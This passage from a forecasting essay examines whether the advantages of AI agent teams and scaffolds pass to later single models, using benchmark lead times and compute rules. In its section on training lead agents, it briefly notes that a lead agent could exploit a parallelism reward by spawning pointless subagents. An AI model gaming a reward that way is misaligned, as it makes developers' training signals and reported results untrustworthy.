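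They then gave two of the models both the command line and the browser. With this richer scaffold, Opus 4.6 rose from 79.1% to 83.0% on the 330 ServiceNow tasks, while Sonnet 4.6 fell from 73.6% to 72.1%. Sonnet used the browser for 82% of its actions, including many that the command line handles faster. Opus, the more capable model, benefited more from the extra scaffolding, but both differences are small enough to be chance.

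Sonnet solved 55 ServiceNow tasks with the command line that it failed with the browser, and 51 with the browser that it failed with the command line. A system that always chose the right interface for each task would have solved 89.1%. A model that learned to choose well would gain from having both, so its developer would have a reason to keep the more elaborate scaffold.

### Harder tasks

The arithmetic of repeated attempts suggests that the team's gain should return on a harder test, because the model's score drops from the top of the scale to the middle. Gao and colleagues found this on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students and the hardest maths set they used, where teams consistently beat the single agent but read about 220 times as many tokens.

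That gap probably did not last. In the model data that Kim and colleagues collected, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 73% on the 2025 competition and GPT-5.2 scored 99%, both without a team, so a team could add at most one point to GPT-5.2's score.

The best evidence that harder tasks reopen the gap comes from web research. After fitting their equation, Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on 100 BrowseComp-Plus tasks. All three had the same score on an index of general ability.

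| Model | Single agent | Best kind of team | Team gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 3 points |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% | 14 points |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | 14 points |

The best kind of team had gained only 2.9 points on average with the nine older models, so the advantage was larger for both Gemini models. Picking the best of four teams after seeing the results favours the teams. With 100 tasks, a difference of 14 points is about twice its standard error, so the exact size is uncertain. Even so, the results show no sign that newer models have stopped benefiting from teams on this test. The gains also fit the 45% rule, since when working alone, GPT-5.2 scored close to the threshold and the Gemini models scored well below it.

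A task's difficulty alone doesn't give teams an advantage. On Terminal-Bench the single agent averaged only 34.4%, yet the best kind of team scored less than a point higher, and teams with a lead agent scored 6.6 points lower than the single agent. Low scores leave room for improvement, but a team can improve on them only if the work divides well or someone can recognise a right answer.

On any one test that suits teams, their advantage over a single agent is likely to shrink as models improve, and researchers will then move to a harder test where it is large again. A forecaster who follows only the old test could easily conclude that the advantage is disappearing, even though it may be as large as ever on the newest and hardest tasks.

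## Which gains stay with the team

Training changes how a model responds to the text and tools it has, so it can't reproduce any part of a team's advantage that comes from something other than its members' behaviour. The team should keep that part of its advantage over the next generation of single models. AlphaGo Zero's search kept this kind of advantage over its own network. Agent teams might keep four such advantages: they can finish sooner, handle material too large for one context window, use facts or permissions that only some members have, and combine models that make different mistakes.

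### Elapsed time

*LAMaS* (2026), a system for planning agent teams, represents a job as a graph whose arrows show which steps must wait for others. The job takes as long as its *critical path*, the slowest chain of dependent steps, but its cost includes every step.

Suppose a lead agent plans for 2 minutes, ten subagents search at the same time for 3 minutes each, and the lead agent then spends 2 minutes combining their findings. The team finishes in 7 minutes, while one agent doing the same steps in order needs 34 minutes. If the next model works twice as fast, a single agent needs 17 minutes and a team of its copies needs 3.5, so the team is still almost five times as fast. Training narrows this ratio only if it teaches the model to do less work. A model that needs three searches instead of ten finishes in 13 minutes alone, while its team still takes 7.

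Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a mode called Agent Swarm in which it can start up to 100 subagents, all running on K2.5. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), compares the swarm with a single agent on WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts from the web. The swarm reached a score of 30% three times as fast as the single agent, and a score of 70% 4.5 times as fast.

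A team's speed can also raise its accuracy score. Moonshot trained the swarm mode on tasks that one agent struggles to finish within a fixed number of reasoning steps and tool calls. On a test with such a limit, unfinished work counts as wrong, so part of the team's higher score comes from saving time. A single agent could make up that part of the gap if the testers lifted the limit.

### More material than one context holds

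On BrowseComp, K2.5 scored 60.6% as a single agent and 78.4% as a swarm, a team gain of 17.8 points. Moonshot attributes much of the swarm's benefit to "context sharding", in which subagents keep separate memories and report only their conclusions, as they do in Claude Research. In Kimi's announcement of the feature, the company argues that a lone agent on a long task faces a "structural ceiling" because it must keep summarising its history, which loses information.

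Moonshot's own results suggest a lower ceiling than that for the scaffold and a higher one for the model. A single K2.5 agent scored 74.9% when its scaffold threw away the history as the context overflowed. This crude fix recovered 14.3 of the 17.8 points without a second agent, leaving only 3.5 for the team. Even those 3.5 points may come from extra compute, because Moonshot compares the two methods by the number of steps on the critical path, which leaves out most of the swarm's work.

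Context windows also grow. K2.5 could take in 256,000 tokens, and Kimi lists a window of 1 million for K3, released in July 2026. Each increase lets one agent handle some tasks that used to need several. Even with a larger window, though, an agent doing five independent subtasks in a row still has the first four in memory when it reaches the fifth, a drawback Epoch AI points out.

Some jobs are too large for the context window of any model now available. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes one such job, a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Anthropic gave 45 copies of its model Claude Mythos Preview the same instructions, their own virtual machines and a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents that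 each searched an assigned part of the code and never communicated.

The coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. This threefold difference doesn't isolate the effect of coordination, because Anthropic had confined the independent agents to core directories, and roughly half of the 266 flaws were outside them. Within those directories, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. Its totals suggest that the coordinating agents kept some lead there, at about 200,000 tokens per core flaw even when counting all the tokens they used elsewhere.

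Most of the apparent gain therefore came from letting the agents choose where to look, and a single agent could have the same freedom. Both methods used many agents, so the experiment can't show how much better 45 agents do than one. A single agent could not fit the work into one context, because 27 million tokens would fill K3's window 27 times. It would have to work through a long series of contexts, relying on notes, and could take up to 45 times as long.

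The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so the coordinating agents missed 9 of the 21 that the others found. Anthropic takes this to mean that the methods complement each other. It also reports that the coordinating agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. It predicts that such teams will eventually beat uncoordinated search, though its results don't yet show this.

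### Facts and permissions that no single agent has

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes what a model can do from what it is authorised to do. A weak model can have broad credentials while one that reasons well has no authority to act. Training cannot give a model credentials or documents it is not allowed to read. If a hospital's agent may open a patient's record and an insurer's agent may open the policy, a better model will not have access to both until somebody changes the rules.

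Teams that have to combine separate information often do it badly. Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss two options, such as two properties to buy, and vote for one. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, and each deciding fact was known to only one agent. Over 400 runs per model, most models chose correctly in only 17–36% of runs, while a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. If four agents voted by tossing coins, the right option would get at least three votes in 31% of runs, so most models' groups did about as well as chance or worse. Small Llama agents in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment failed in much the same way.

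Groups of Claude Mythos 5 did much better, choosing correctly about 85% of the time. The absorption argument predicts that gains pass from teams to single models, but this gain went the other way. A single agent that may see all the facts already beats the team, so there is no team gain to absorb. When rules keep the facts apart, a better model improves the team because its members are more willing to press a fact that nobody else has and to believe a colleague who does.

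They also need to know whom to believe. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy at higher rates of lying, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

Forecasters will rarely see this kind of gain in their data, because benchmarks usually give every system the same access, which removes the cases where only a team can do the job.

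### Different models and different mistakes

Copies of one model tend to make similar choices. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once to build a computer game, 18 of them gave their first line of development the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another run, Anthropic asked a group of agents to make something impressive, and over half built either ray tracers, which are programs that draw realistic images, or compilers that can compile themselves. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into the same failures.

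Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, put a number on this. They had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers to a question was true, and measured how strongly the copies' errors were correlated. With *N* agents and a correlation of *ρ*, the group is worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. At the measured correlation of 0.70, ten copies are worth 1.4. Adding more hardly helps, because the expression can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is also about 1.4. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time and one agent alone 70.2%, and the accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 69.6% with anywhere from 5 to 40 agents.

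Models from different developers make less similar mistakes. Across four families of small models, the correlation between their mistakes was 0.40, so ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. This gain depends on having access to the other models, because a single model makes only its own mistakes. A developer could train one model on the correct answers of several others, but AgentArk tried this with five different teachers and gained little.

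The gain is also smaller than the number of models suggests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.77 between forecasting models and estimates that three such models are worth 1.3 independent forecasters. Begin and colleagues' formula gives 1.2 for three models and at most 1.3 for any number of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The gain may also shrink over time. Begin and colleagues cite *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of more than 350 models, for the finding that errors become more correlated as models become more capable.

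Part of the similarity comes from training. Many developers finish a model with *preference optimisation*, which makes answers that raters preferred more likely. In the open model Tulu 3, this stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion weights, and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. This similarity can shrink a team's gain without any absorption. The experiments cover only two-answer questions that target common misconceptions, which may make the errors look more alike than they would elsewhere.

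Instructions can restore some of the variety. When Begin and colleagues told ten copies to act as a sceptic, a subject expert and so on, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 and accuracy did not drop. One model could take on those roles in turn, so it could absorb this part of the gain, but not the part that needs another company's model.

### Training a model to run the team

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain set out the main rival to the absorption argument in a piece for Epoch AI. They forecast that scripted roles will fade while teams remain. Users of GPT-4 once had to add "let's think step by step", until training made that unnecessary. Ho and Denain expect training to do the same to prompts that fix how many subagents to start, because developers have the computing power to let models practise working together, and a model that knows the task can divide it better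 than a script written in advance.

Ho and Denain acknowledge that teams cost more, which matters to price-sensitive consumers, but they think better results in programming are worth the money. They also acknowledge that teams help only when a task splits into parts that need little shared context. They believe most economically valuable tasks do, but call the true proportion an open question. Later evidence on this point is less encouraging. In Kim and colleagues' six tests, the best kind of team gained more than 4 points on only one, though those teams followed fixed designs. Ho and Denain limit their forecast to one or two years and allow that a future model might do the parallel work internally.

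Kimi's swarm, announced five months later, is close to what they described. Moonshot trained the lead agent by reinforcement learning to decide when to start subagents and what to give them. According to Moonshot's help page *Agent Swarm*, the subagents' weights stay frozen during this training, which makes it easier to tell whether a good result came from a good division of work. The lead agent earns reward for the quality of the final answer, parallel work and completed subtasks. The training prompts are tasks on which dividing the work helps, but they don't include instructions to do so.

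Moonshot had to push the model towards teamwork because the lead agent otherwise tended to do everything in sequence, a failure the company calls "serial collapse". The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2.5, claims most powerful open-weight model* describes the remedy, a reward that favours parallel work early in training and quality later. The lead agent could also exploit this reward by starting pointless subagents. A model that has never managed a team will do so badly at first, and reinforcement learning may then discourage delegation before the model gets good at it. Serial collapse therefore doesn't have to mean, as an advocate of absorption could argue, that a single agent is the natural result of training.

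Anthropic's August 2026 experiments support the first half of Epoch AI's forecast. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building an online fantasy game. Some groups were told to organise themselves, some had set teams for programming, art and testing, and some had a chief executive who assigned the work. The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad.

The underlying model mattered much more. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but merged few, because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs because each agent mostly kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5's agents shared files and still merged their work. Anthropic does not say whether it trained Sonnet 5 to cooperate, but it writes that smarter individual models do not automatically coordinate well. If that is right, developers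 will have to train models to coordinate.

It is unclear how many gains stay with the team. Chenchen Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveyed 84 papers and systems up to May 2026 and found Kimi to be the clearest public case of a trained lead agent. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both run several agents, but neither company discloses whether it trains models to lead them. Zhang divides the lead agent's job into five decisions: when to start a subagent, which agent to give the work to, how to communicate, how to combine results and when to stop. Zhang found no method that uses reinforcement learning to train the last decision.

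Kimi is an example of how the fourth step of the absorption argument can fail even when the third succeeds. Training moved the lead agent's job from the scaffold into the weights, so the next model doesn't need a script to form a team, but it still forms one.

### Where the single model ends

Several companies sell such teams under one model's name, so it is unclear what counts as "the next single model" in the prediction. Epoch AI cites xAI's Grok 4 Heavy and OpenAI's o3-pro as early examples. Both have several instances attempt the same task. Later products also use different models or divide the work.

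| Product | What the user chooses | What runs |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Heavy, o3-pro | One model | Several instances, all on the same task |
| K3 Swarm | One entry in the Kimi app's list of models | A lead agent with up to 300 subagents |
| OpenRouter's Fusion Router | A router and a model to write the answer | Up to eight models with web access, and a judge that compares their answers |
| Sakana Fugu | One model | A lead agent that passes work to specialised models |

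The newsletter writer maeste describes the last two in *It looks like a model, it's a team*. The article reports second-hand that Fugu's scores on programming and science tests are the best available. According to maeste, evaluations should now measure the team and whoever directs it, and such systems work best where something can verify the answers.

Zhu and Cai offer a cleaner way to describe any such score. They write the system under test as

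*S* = (*M*, *H*, *E*, *U*)

where *M* is the model, *H* the scaffold, *E* the environment in which it acts and *U* the person or institution that gives it a goal and authority. A benchmark measures *S*, so its result does not belong to *M* alone. The question for the absorption argument is how much of *H* a forecaster counts as part of the "single model", and whether the answer stays the same from one release to the next.

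How much of the Kimi models' team gain has passed to the single model depends on how the single agent was run. The Decoder's *Open-weight Kimi K2.6 takes on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6* gives K2.6, released in April 2026, a BrowseComp score of 83.2%. A guide from Verdent puts the K2.6 swarm 7.9 points above the K2.5 swarm, which works out to 86.3%, a team gain of 3.1 points. All these figures come from Moonshot. If the 83.2% is the score of a plain agent, the gain fell from 17.8 points to 3.1 in three months, which would be strong evidence that the single model absorbed it. If the agent was discarding old history as it went, the earlier gain to compare it with is 3.5 points, and almost nothing changed.

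Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Moonshot compares its swarm's 78.4% with 77.9% for GPT-5.2 Pro, in a table that otherwise lists single agents. Epoch AI lists the earlier GPT-5 Pro as a product that runs several instances. If GPT-5.2 Pro also does, the half-point lead is one team's lead over another.

If anything sold under one name counts as a single model, a developer can fulfil the prediction by selling last year's team under this year's name, with no training and no reduction in the team's costs. A stricter definition allows only one agent that works in one context at a time, with notes and tools but no other agents. This definition makes the prediction narrower but worth testing.

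Within the stricter boundary, the argument covers the accuracy a team gains from repeated attempts, checks a program can run, and roles that differ only in their instructions. It also covers the gain from extra context, up to the amount of material that longer windows and better note-keeping can handle, which on BrowseComp was most of it. It does not cover gains from shorter elapsed time, separate access or the independent judgement of another company's model. Time is the exception that matters most to a forecaster, because other models add less than their number suggests and tests seldom involve separate access. A team's score on a test with a tight time limit is a poor guide to what the next model can do alone under the same limit, unless that model has learned to reach the answer in far fewer steps.

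## How far ahead a team's result looks

Some gains can pass from a team to a single model, and a forecaster needs to know how soon. The *lead time* of a result is the time between a team or other scaffolded system reaching a score and the first single model matching it. Single models improve even without training on a team's work, so a short lead time suggests absorption only if it is shorter than ordinary progress would produce.

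### Scaffolded records and the models that matched them

The best-documented records come from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, each pair showing a grid before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and gets two guesses at applying it to a new grid. The foundation scores verified results on 120 non-public puzzles, so memorised answers are unlikely.

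A scaffold from the start-up Poetiq, which has Gemini 3 Pro refine its answers, scored 54.0% at $30.57 per puzzle, a verified result that IntuitionLabs dates to 5 December 2025. Six days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 54.2% at $15.72 per puzzle.

But GPT-5.2 Pro may run several instances, as OpenAI's earlier Pro products did. The ordinary GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% for $1.90 per puzzle, about one puzzle short of Poetiq's result. The lead time is six days if GPT-5.2 Pro counts as a single model. If only one agent working in one context counts, the lead time is at least two months, because no single model had matched Poetiq 60 days later.

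The next record came on 3 February 2026, when ARC Prize announced a score of 72.9%. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes the system, which one independent researcher built. For each puzzle, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 produce up to 29 candidate answers. Eight come from reading the grids as text, ten from looking at a picture of them and eleven from writing a program that transforms them. If the early candidates agree, the system stops. Otherwise, three copies of GPT-5.2 each read all the candidates' reasoning together and pick two answers, and a points system combines their picks.

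Land chose this design because the most common answer to a hard puzzle is often wrong, and a vote would then discard the right one. The public puzzles contain 167 grids to complete, and the judges got seven more of them right than a majority vote would have. The judges accounted for only 13% of the cost.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists a single model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 89.2% on 9 June 2026, so the lead time was at most 126 days from the announcement, or 176 days from 15 December, when Land submitted the system. It was probably shorter, since Fable 5 beat the record by 16 points and is unlikely to have been the first single model to pass it. Land already noted that newer single models had narrowed the gap.

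A later version of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think may have been the first to close the gap. But Google describes Deep Think as exploring several ideas in parallel, so it raises the same question as GPT-5.2 Pro. The preview version in Land's comparison scored 45.1% and cost $77.16 per puzzle, about twice as much as Land's system.

The lead time also depends on which company's next model is considered. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched Land's 72.9% exactly on 10 September, 219 days after Land's announcement, and also matched Land's 94.5% on the easier ARC-AGI-1. But xAI's Grok 4.7 reached only 61.4% on 21 September, and Meta's Muse Spark Open only 57.5% on 15 October, more than eight months after the announcement.

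It is unclear from these scores whether any developer learned from Land's system. Land published the code and more than 7 million lines of prompts, answers and judges' transcripts from the public puzzles, so a developer could have trained on them.

The lead time is harder to measure in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of research-level problems. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, which Epoch AI lists as an unreleased system dated 8 May 2026, reportedly solved 48% of the Tier 4 problems. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra 118 days later, on 3 September. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* gives Astra's score as 97.6%, which OpenAI rounds to 98%.

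Those two scores come from different versions of the test. In June, Epoch AI published a corrected set that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A faulty answer key marks some right answers wrong, so the co-mathematician might have scored well above 48% on the corrected problems. A single model would then have taken longer to match it than the raw scores imply. The lead could also have been shorter, because GPT-6 Astra solved almost every problem and a weaker model may have passed the co-mathematician before September.

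There is a smaller record for ARC-AGI-3, a later test in which an agent plays unfamiliar games. According to *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*, ARC Prize adapted an agent scaffold called OpenClaw to the games, gave it memory and the ability to run code, and reported a score of 5.2% on 15 May 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, released on 9 July, scored 13.3% on the public games without such a scaffold.

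| Test | Scaffolded result | Single model that equalled it | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Poetiq, 54.0%, 5 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 54.2%, 11 December 2025 | 6 days, or 60 to 186 days if Pro models don't count |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Land, 72.9%, 3 February 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 89.2%, 9 June 2026 | At most 126 days |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | AI co-mathematician, 48%, 8 May 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 97.6%, 3 September 2026 | At most 118 days, on different problem sets |
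| ARC-AGI-3, public games | OpenClaw, 5.2%, 15 May 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 13.3%, 9 July 2026 | At most 55 days |

In all four cases a single model matched the scaffolded score within about six months. In three of them it scored far higher, so the scaffolded score was a poor estimate of the later model's performance and worked better as a minimum.

### OpenAI's Pro models on a common scale

OpenAI's Pro models allow more regular measurement, because each has an ordinary version to compare it with. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so researchers can compare models released years apart. The units are arbitrary, with GPT-4 at about 126 and GPT-5 at 150.

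Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and has risen by about 15 a year since. Dividing a Pro model's advantage over its ordinary version by that pace gives the time general progress would take to add as many points. The table compares this with the actual lead, which is the time until a model without the Pro label scored higher.

| Pro model | Points above its ordinary version | Time the trend needs | First non-Pro model to pass it | Actual lead |
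|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 0.45 | 11 days | GPT-5 | 58 days |
| GPT-5 Pro | 0.29 | 7 days | Gemini 3 Pro | 42 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.76 | 43 days | GPT-5.3 Codex | 56 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2.06 | 50 days | GPT-5.5 | 49 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 3.04 | 74 days | Claude Fable 5 | 47 days |

The Pro models' actual leads averaged 50 days, compared with 37 for the trend times, which is evidence against developers absorbing the Pro advantage unusually fast. Only GPT-5.5 Pro's lead was much shorter than its trend time. Models also arrive in jumps, so a Pro model may keep its lead because nobody releases anything for a few weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place on the index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median stay was about seven weeks, so the Pro models stayed ahead for about as long as a typical leader.

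Two of the five models that ended a Pro lead came from Google and Anthropic, which had no access to OpenAI's internal transcripts. Against only OpenAI's non-Pro models, the leads lasted 58, 65, 56 and 49 days. GPT-5.5 Pro was still ahead 77 days after its release, when GPT-5.6 Sol came out and scored 0.65 points lower. This pattern is roughly what step 4 of the argument predicts, but OpenAI's models would also have improved without any training on Pro runs.

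Some of these dates depend on tiny differences in score. GPT-5.5 passed GPT-5.4 Pro by 0.12 points, but Epoch AI gives each score a 90% confidence interval about 5 points wide. In an earlier edition of the scores, Claude Fable 5 is 0.29 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, so GPT-5.5 Pro's lead would not have ended in June.

### From extra tokens to months

When a test has no series of past scores, a forecaster can try to estimate the lead time from how much more computing the team uses. In his essay for Forethought, Ord gives a rule of thumb for this:

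effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Training here means pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text), inference means test-time compute, and an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Ord draws on Jones (2021), who studied programs that play Hex, and on a 2023 review of several techniques by Villalobos and Atkinson. He concludes from these that ten times as much inference often improves performance as much as adding 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude of pre-training would. His weight of 0.7 is within that range.

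Anthropic's research team, with about 3.75 times the tokens of a single agent, makes a convenient example. The steps are:

1. log₁₀ 3.75 = 0.57, so the team uses 0.57 orders of magnitude more inference.
2. 0.7 × 0.57 = 0.40, which is equivalent to about 2.5 times the training compute.
3. If training compute grows 5 times a year and better algorithms make it 3 times as effective, effective compute grows 15 times a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude.
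4. 0.40 / 1.18 = 0.34 years, or about four months.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Epoch AI estimated the fivefold growth for 2020 to 2024, but by early 2025 Ord thought the rate had fallen, perhaps to zero.

| Assumptions | Lead time |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 4.1 months |
| Weight of 0.5 instead of 0.7 | 2.9 months |
| Weight of 1 | 5.9 months |
| Ten times the tokens instead of 3.75 times | 7.1 months |
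| No growth in training compute, only better algorithms | 10.1 months |
| Weight of 1 and only better algorithms | 14.4 months |

With the same team and the same tokens, the estimates run from about 3 months to more than 14.

We can also check the rule against Land's system, using cost as a proxy for computing. The system cost about 20 times as much per puzzle as the ordinary GPT-5.2, which supplied 21 of its 29 candidates. The rule gives a lead of 9.4 months with the example's growth rates, but the actual lead was at most 4.1 months from the announcement, or 5.8 from submission. Land suspects that failed requests to OpenAI's servers roughly doubled the bill. Using the cost on the public puzzles instead shortens the estimate to 7.3 months, which is still too long.

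The rule fits GPT-5.2 Pro even less well. The model cost about eight times as much per puzzle as the ordinary model, so the rule predicts a lead of 6.6 months, but a non-Pro model passed GPT-5.2 Pro on the index after 56 days. Its 1.76-point advantage equals only 43 days of progress. The weight would have to be about 0.15 to match that.

One reason may be that extra computing often stops helping beyond a certain point, as Ord warns. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 87.5% with 172 times the computing. Under the rule, that increase in computing counts as 16 months of progress, but it raised the score by about 12 points. Another reason may be that models have improved faster than growth in pre-training alone would suggest. Epoch AI notes that the index began rising faster at about the time developers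 turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

Falling prices give another way to estimate how far ahead a team's result is. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling by a factor of 13 a year. At that rate, a team that costs 3.75 times as much as one agent would fall to the agent's current price in about six months. A single model might match the team's performance earlier or later than that.

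Ord's formula does not include training on a team's work. The four months in the example come entirely from larger training runs and better algorithms, so a forecaster who observes a four-month lead has seen what the formula predicts without absorption.

### Remembered successes and double counting

People notice the scaffolds that set records and overlook those that add nothing. Suppose twenty groups build scaffolds that each have a true average of 50%, and each group takes its own test of 120 questions. One score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 120), or about 4.6 points, so the best of the twenty will typically score 58% or 59% by luck. Quoting that score as the state of the art would credit scaffolding with a gain of more than eight points that does not exist. If the groups all took the same test, their errors would be correlated and the effect would be smaller.

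A scaffold can also succeed because its designer knew the test. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes an experiment with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made scaffold, scored 97.1% on a game the scaffold was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Someone forecasting from the 97.1% alone would have badly misjudged how well the next model would play new games.

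Land's account is unusual in listing what failed. Step-by-step reasoning templates and repeated refinement made the candidate answers more alike and lowered the score. Using models from three companies as judges worked less well than using three copies of GPT-5.2. Land also tuned the system on the public puzzles, where it scored 76.1%, about three points more than on the hidden ones. Land attributes part of that gap to technical limits in the official run.

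The table of lead times also has a selection problem, because it includes only team results that a single model has since matched. A team result still unmatched after a year has no end date, so the table omits it. Such omissions make lead times look shorter than they are.

A forecaster who adds a team's advantage to a trend that already contains it counts that advantage twice. Epoch AI fits a trend of 14 points a year to 13 record-setting models, five of which are Pro models. Replacing the Pro models with the ordinary models that would otherwise have held the record gives a trend of about 13 points a year.

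The starting score affects the forecast more than the yearly gain does. At the end of April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led the index with 161.7, and adding 14 points for a year of progress gives about 176. The ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, and adding 13 points gives about 172 for a single model a year later. The four-point gap between these forecasts equals more than three months of progress. A forecaster who starts from 161.7 and adds a few more points because "teams are ahead" counts the Pro advantage twice.

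Land's summary lists 54.0% on ARC-AGI-2 as the score of Gemini 3 Pro alone, but the full table credits it to Poetiq's scaffold. Anyone who took the number from the summary would have mistakenly included a scaffolded score in a series of single-model scores.

### An open test on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of the absorption argument whose result is not yet known. An agent has to explore each game without instructions, work out the aim and reach it. The score for each level is the human's number of actions divided by the agent's, squared and capped at 100%, so an agent that needs 25% more actions than the human gets 64%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

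ARC Prize now reports two results for some models. In the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features from the model's developer to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. Both harnesses run a single agent, so the 37-point difference comes from the harness, not from teamwork.

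Comparing scores across the two harnesses has already misled people. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7%. On that harness, the newer model scored 55 points higher than Sol, and the change of harness added the other 37.

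Ord's rule is of little use here. On the games that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were almost four times as fast. Astra scored 96.7% in that harness even with its reasoning effort set to none. The scaffold helped by preserving information, so a prediction based on its token count would show no lead.

A single model has already caught up with this kind of scaffold once. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) reports that retaining reasoning and condensing histories raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra beat 38.3% in the Standard harness 36 days later. Astra was tested on the hidden games, which were harder for Sol, so the comparison probably understates Astra's lead.

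It is unclear when a model will reach 99% in the Standard harness. A model could get there by learning to write better notes. The Decoder reports that the ARC Prize Foundation expects the best scaffold ideas to move into models, as chain-of-thought prompting did. By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%. But the same list has GPT-6 at 99.95%, so it seems to show each model's score in its better harness, and it doesn't establish whether GPT-6.2 reached 99% in the Standard one.

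The financial motive behind step 4 is weaker here because the scaffold is cheaper. Astra's best run with the scaffold cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for its best run in the Standard harness. OpenAI may see no reason to train a model to do without features that save money. If the gap persists, it could be because training cannot close it or because no developer tried.

### A rule for forecasters

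The evidence above suggests that when a scaffolded system sets a verified record on a test with hidden questions and checkable answers, the best single model from any developer will equal it in about three months, though anything from one to six months would be unsurprising. This rough rule applies only to gains that one model can reproduce, so it excludes advantages in elapsed time or access to information.

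The range is a judgement based on nine cases, the five Pro models and the four records in the first table, and has no statistical confidence level. Three of the nine leads are upper limits, so the true leads may be shorter. The selection problem has the opposite effect, so the six-month end is more likely to be too short than too long. The range should be wider for a single developer's next model, because OpenAI's own models usually passed its Pro models in about two months, while xAI and Meta had not matched Land's score after more than seven months.

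Adjusting the forecast for the size of the gain does not help when the gain is small. For the five Pro models, a flat guess of seven weeks is off by 5 days on average, while dividing each gain by the trend of 15 points a year gives a guess that is off by 25 days. The comparison favors the flat guess, because the seven weeks come partly from the same data, but the size of a Pro model's lead clearly had little to do with how long it lasted. Larger gains such as Land's may take longer to match, though a single model matched Land's within about four months.

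Before using the rule, a forecaster should check the trend in single-model scores. Suppose a team scores 60% in January on a test where the best single agent scores 45%. Under the rule, a single model would reach 60% around April, with a range from February to July. If single agents have been gaining 5 points a month, extending that trend also gives April, so the team's result has not changed the forecast.

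The team's result can still be useful when few earlier scores exist, or when the trend might be about to flatten. It shows that current models can find answers to enough of the questions that a single agent stuck at 45% has not run into faulty questions or a limit of the test. As a forecast, the team's 60% should be a minimum. Land's record of 72.9% would have been 16 points too low as a forecast for Claude Fable 5, a leading model of June 2026.

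## What this means for risk thresholds

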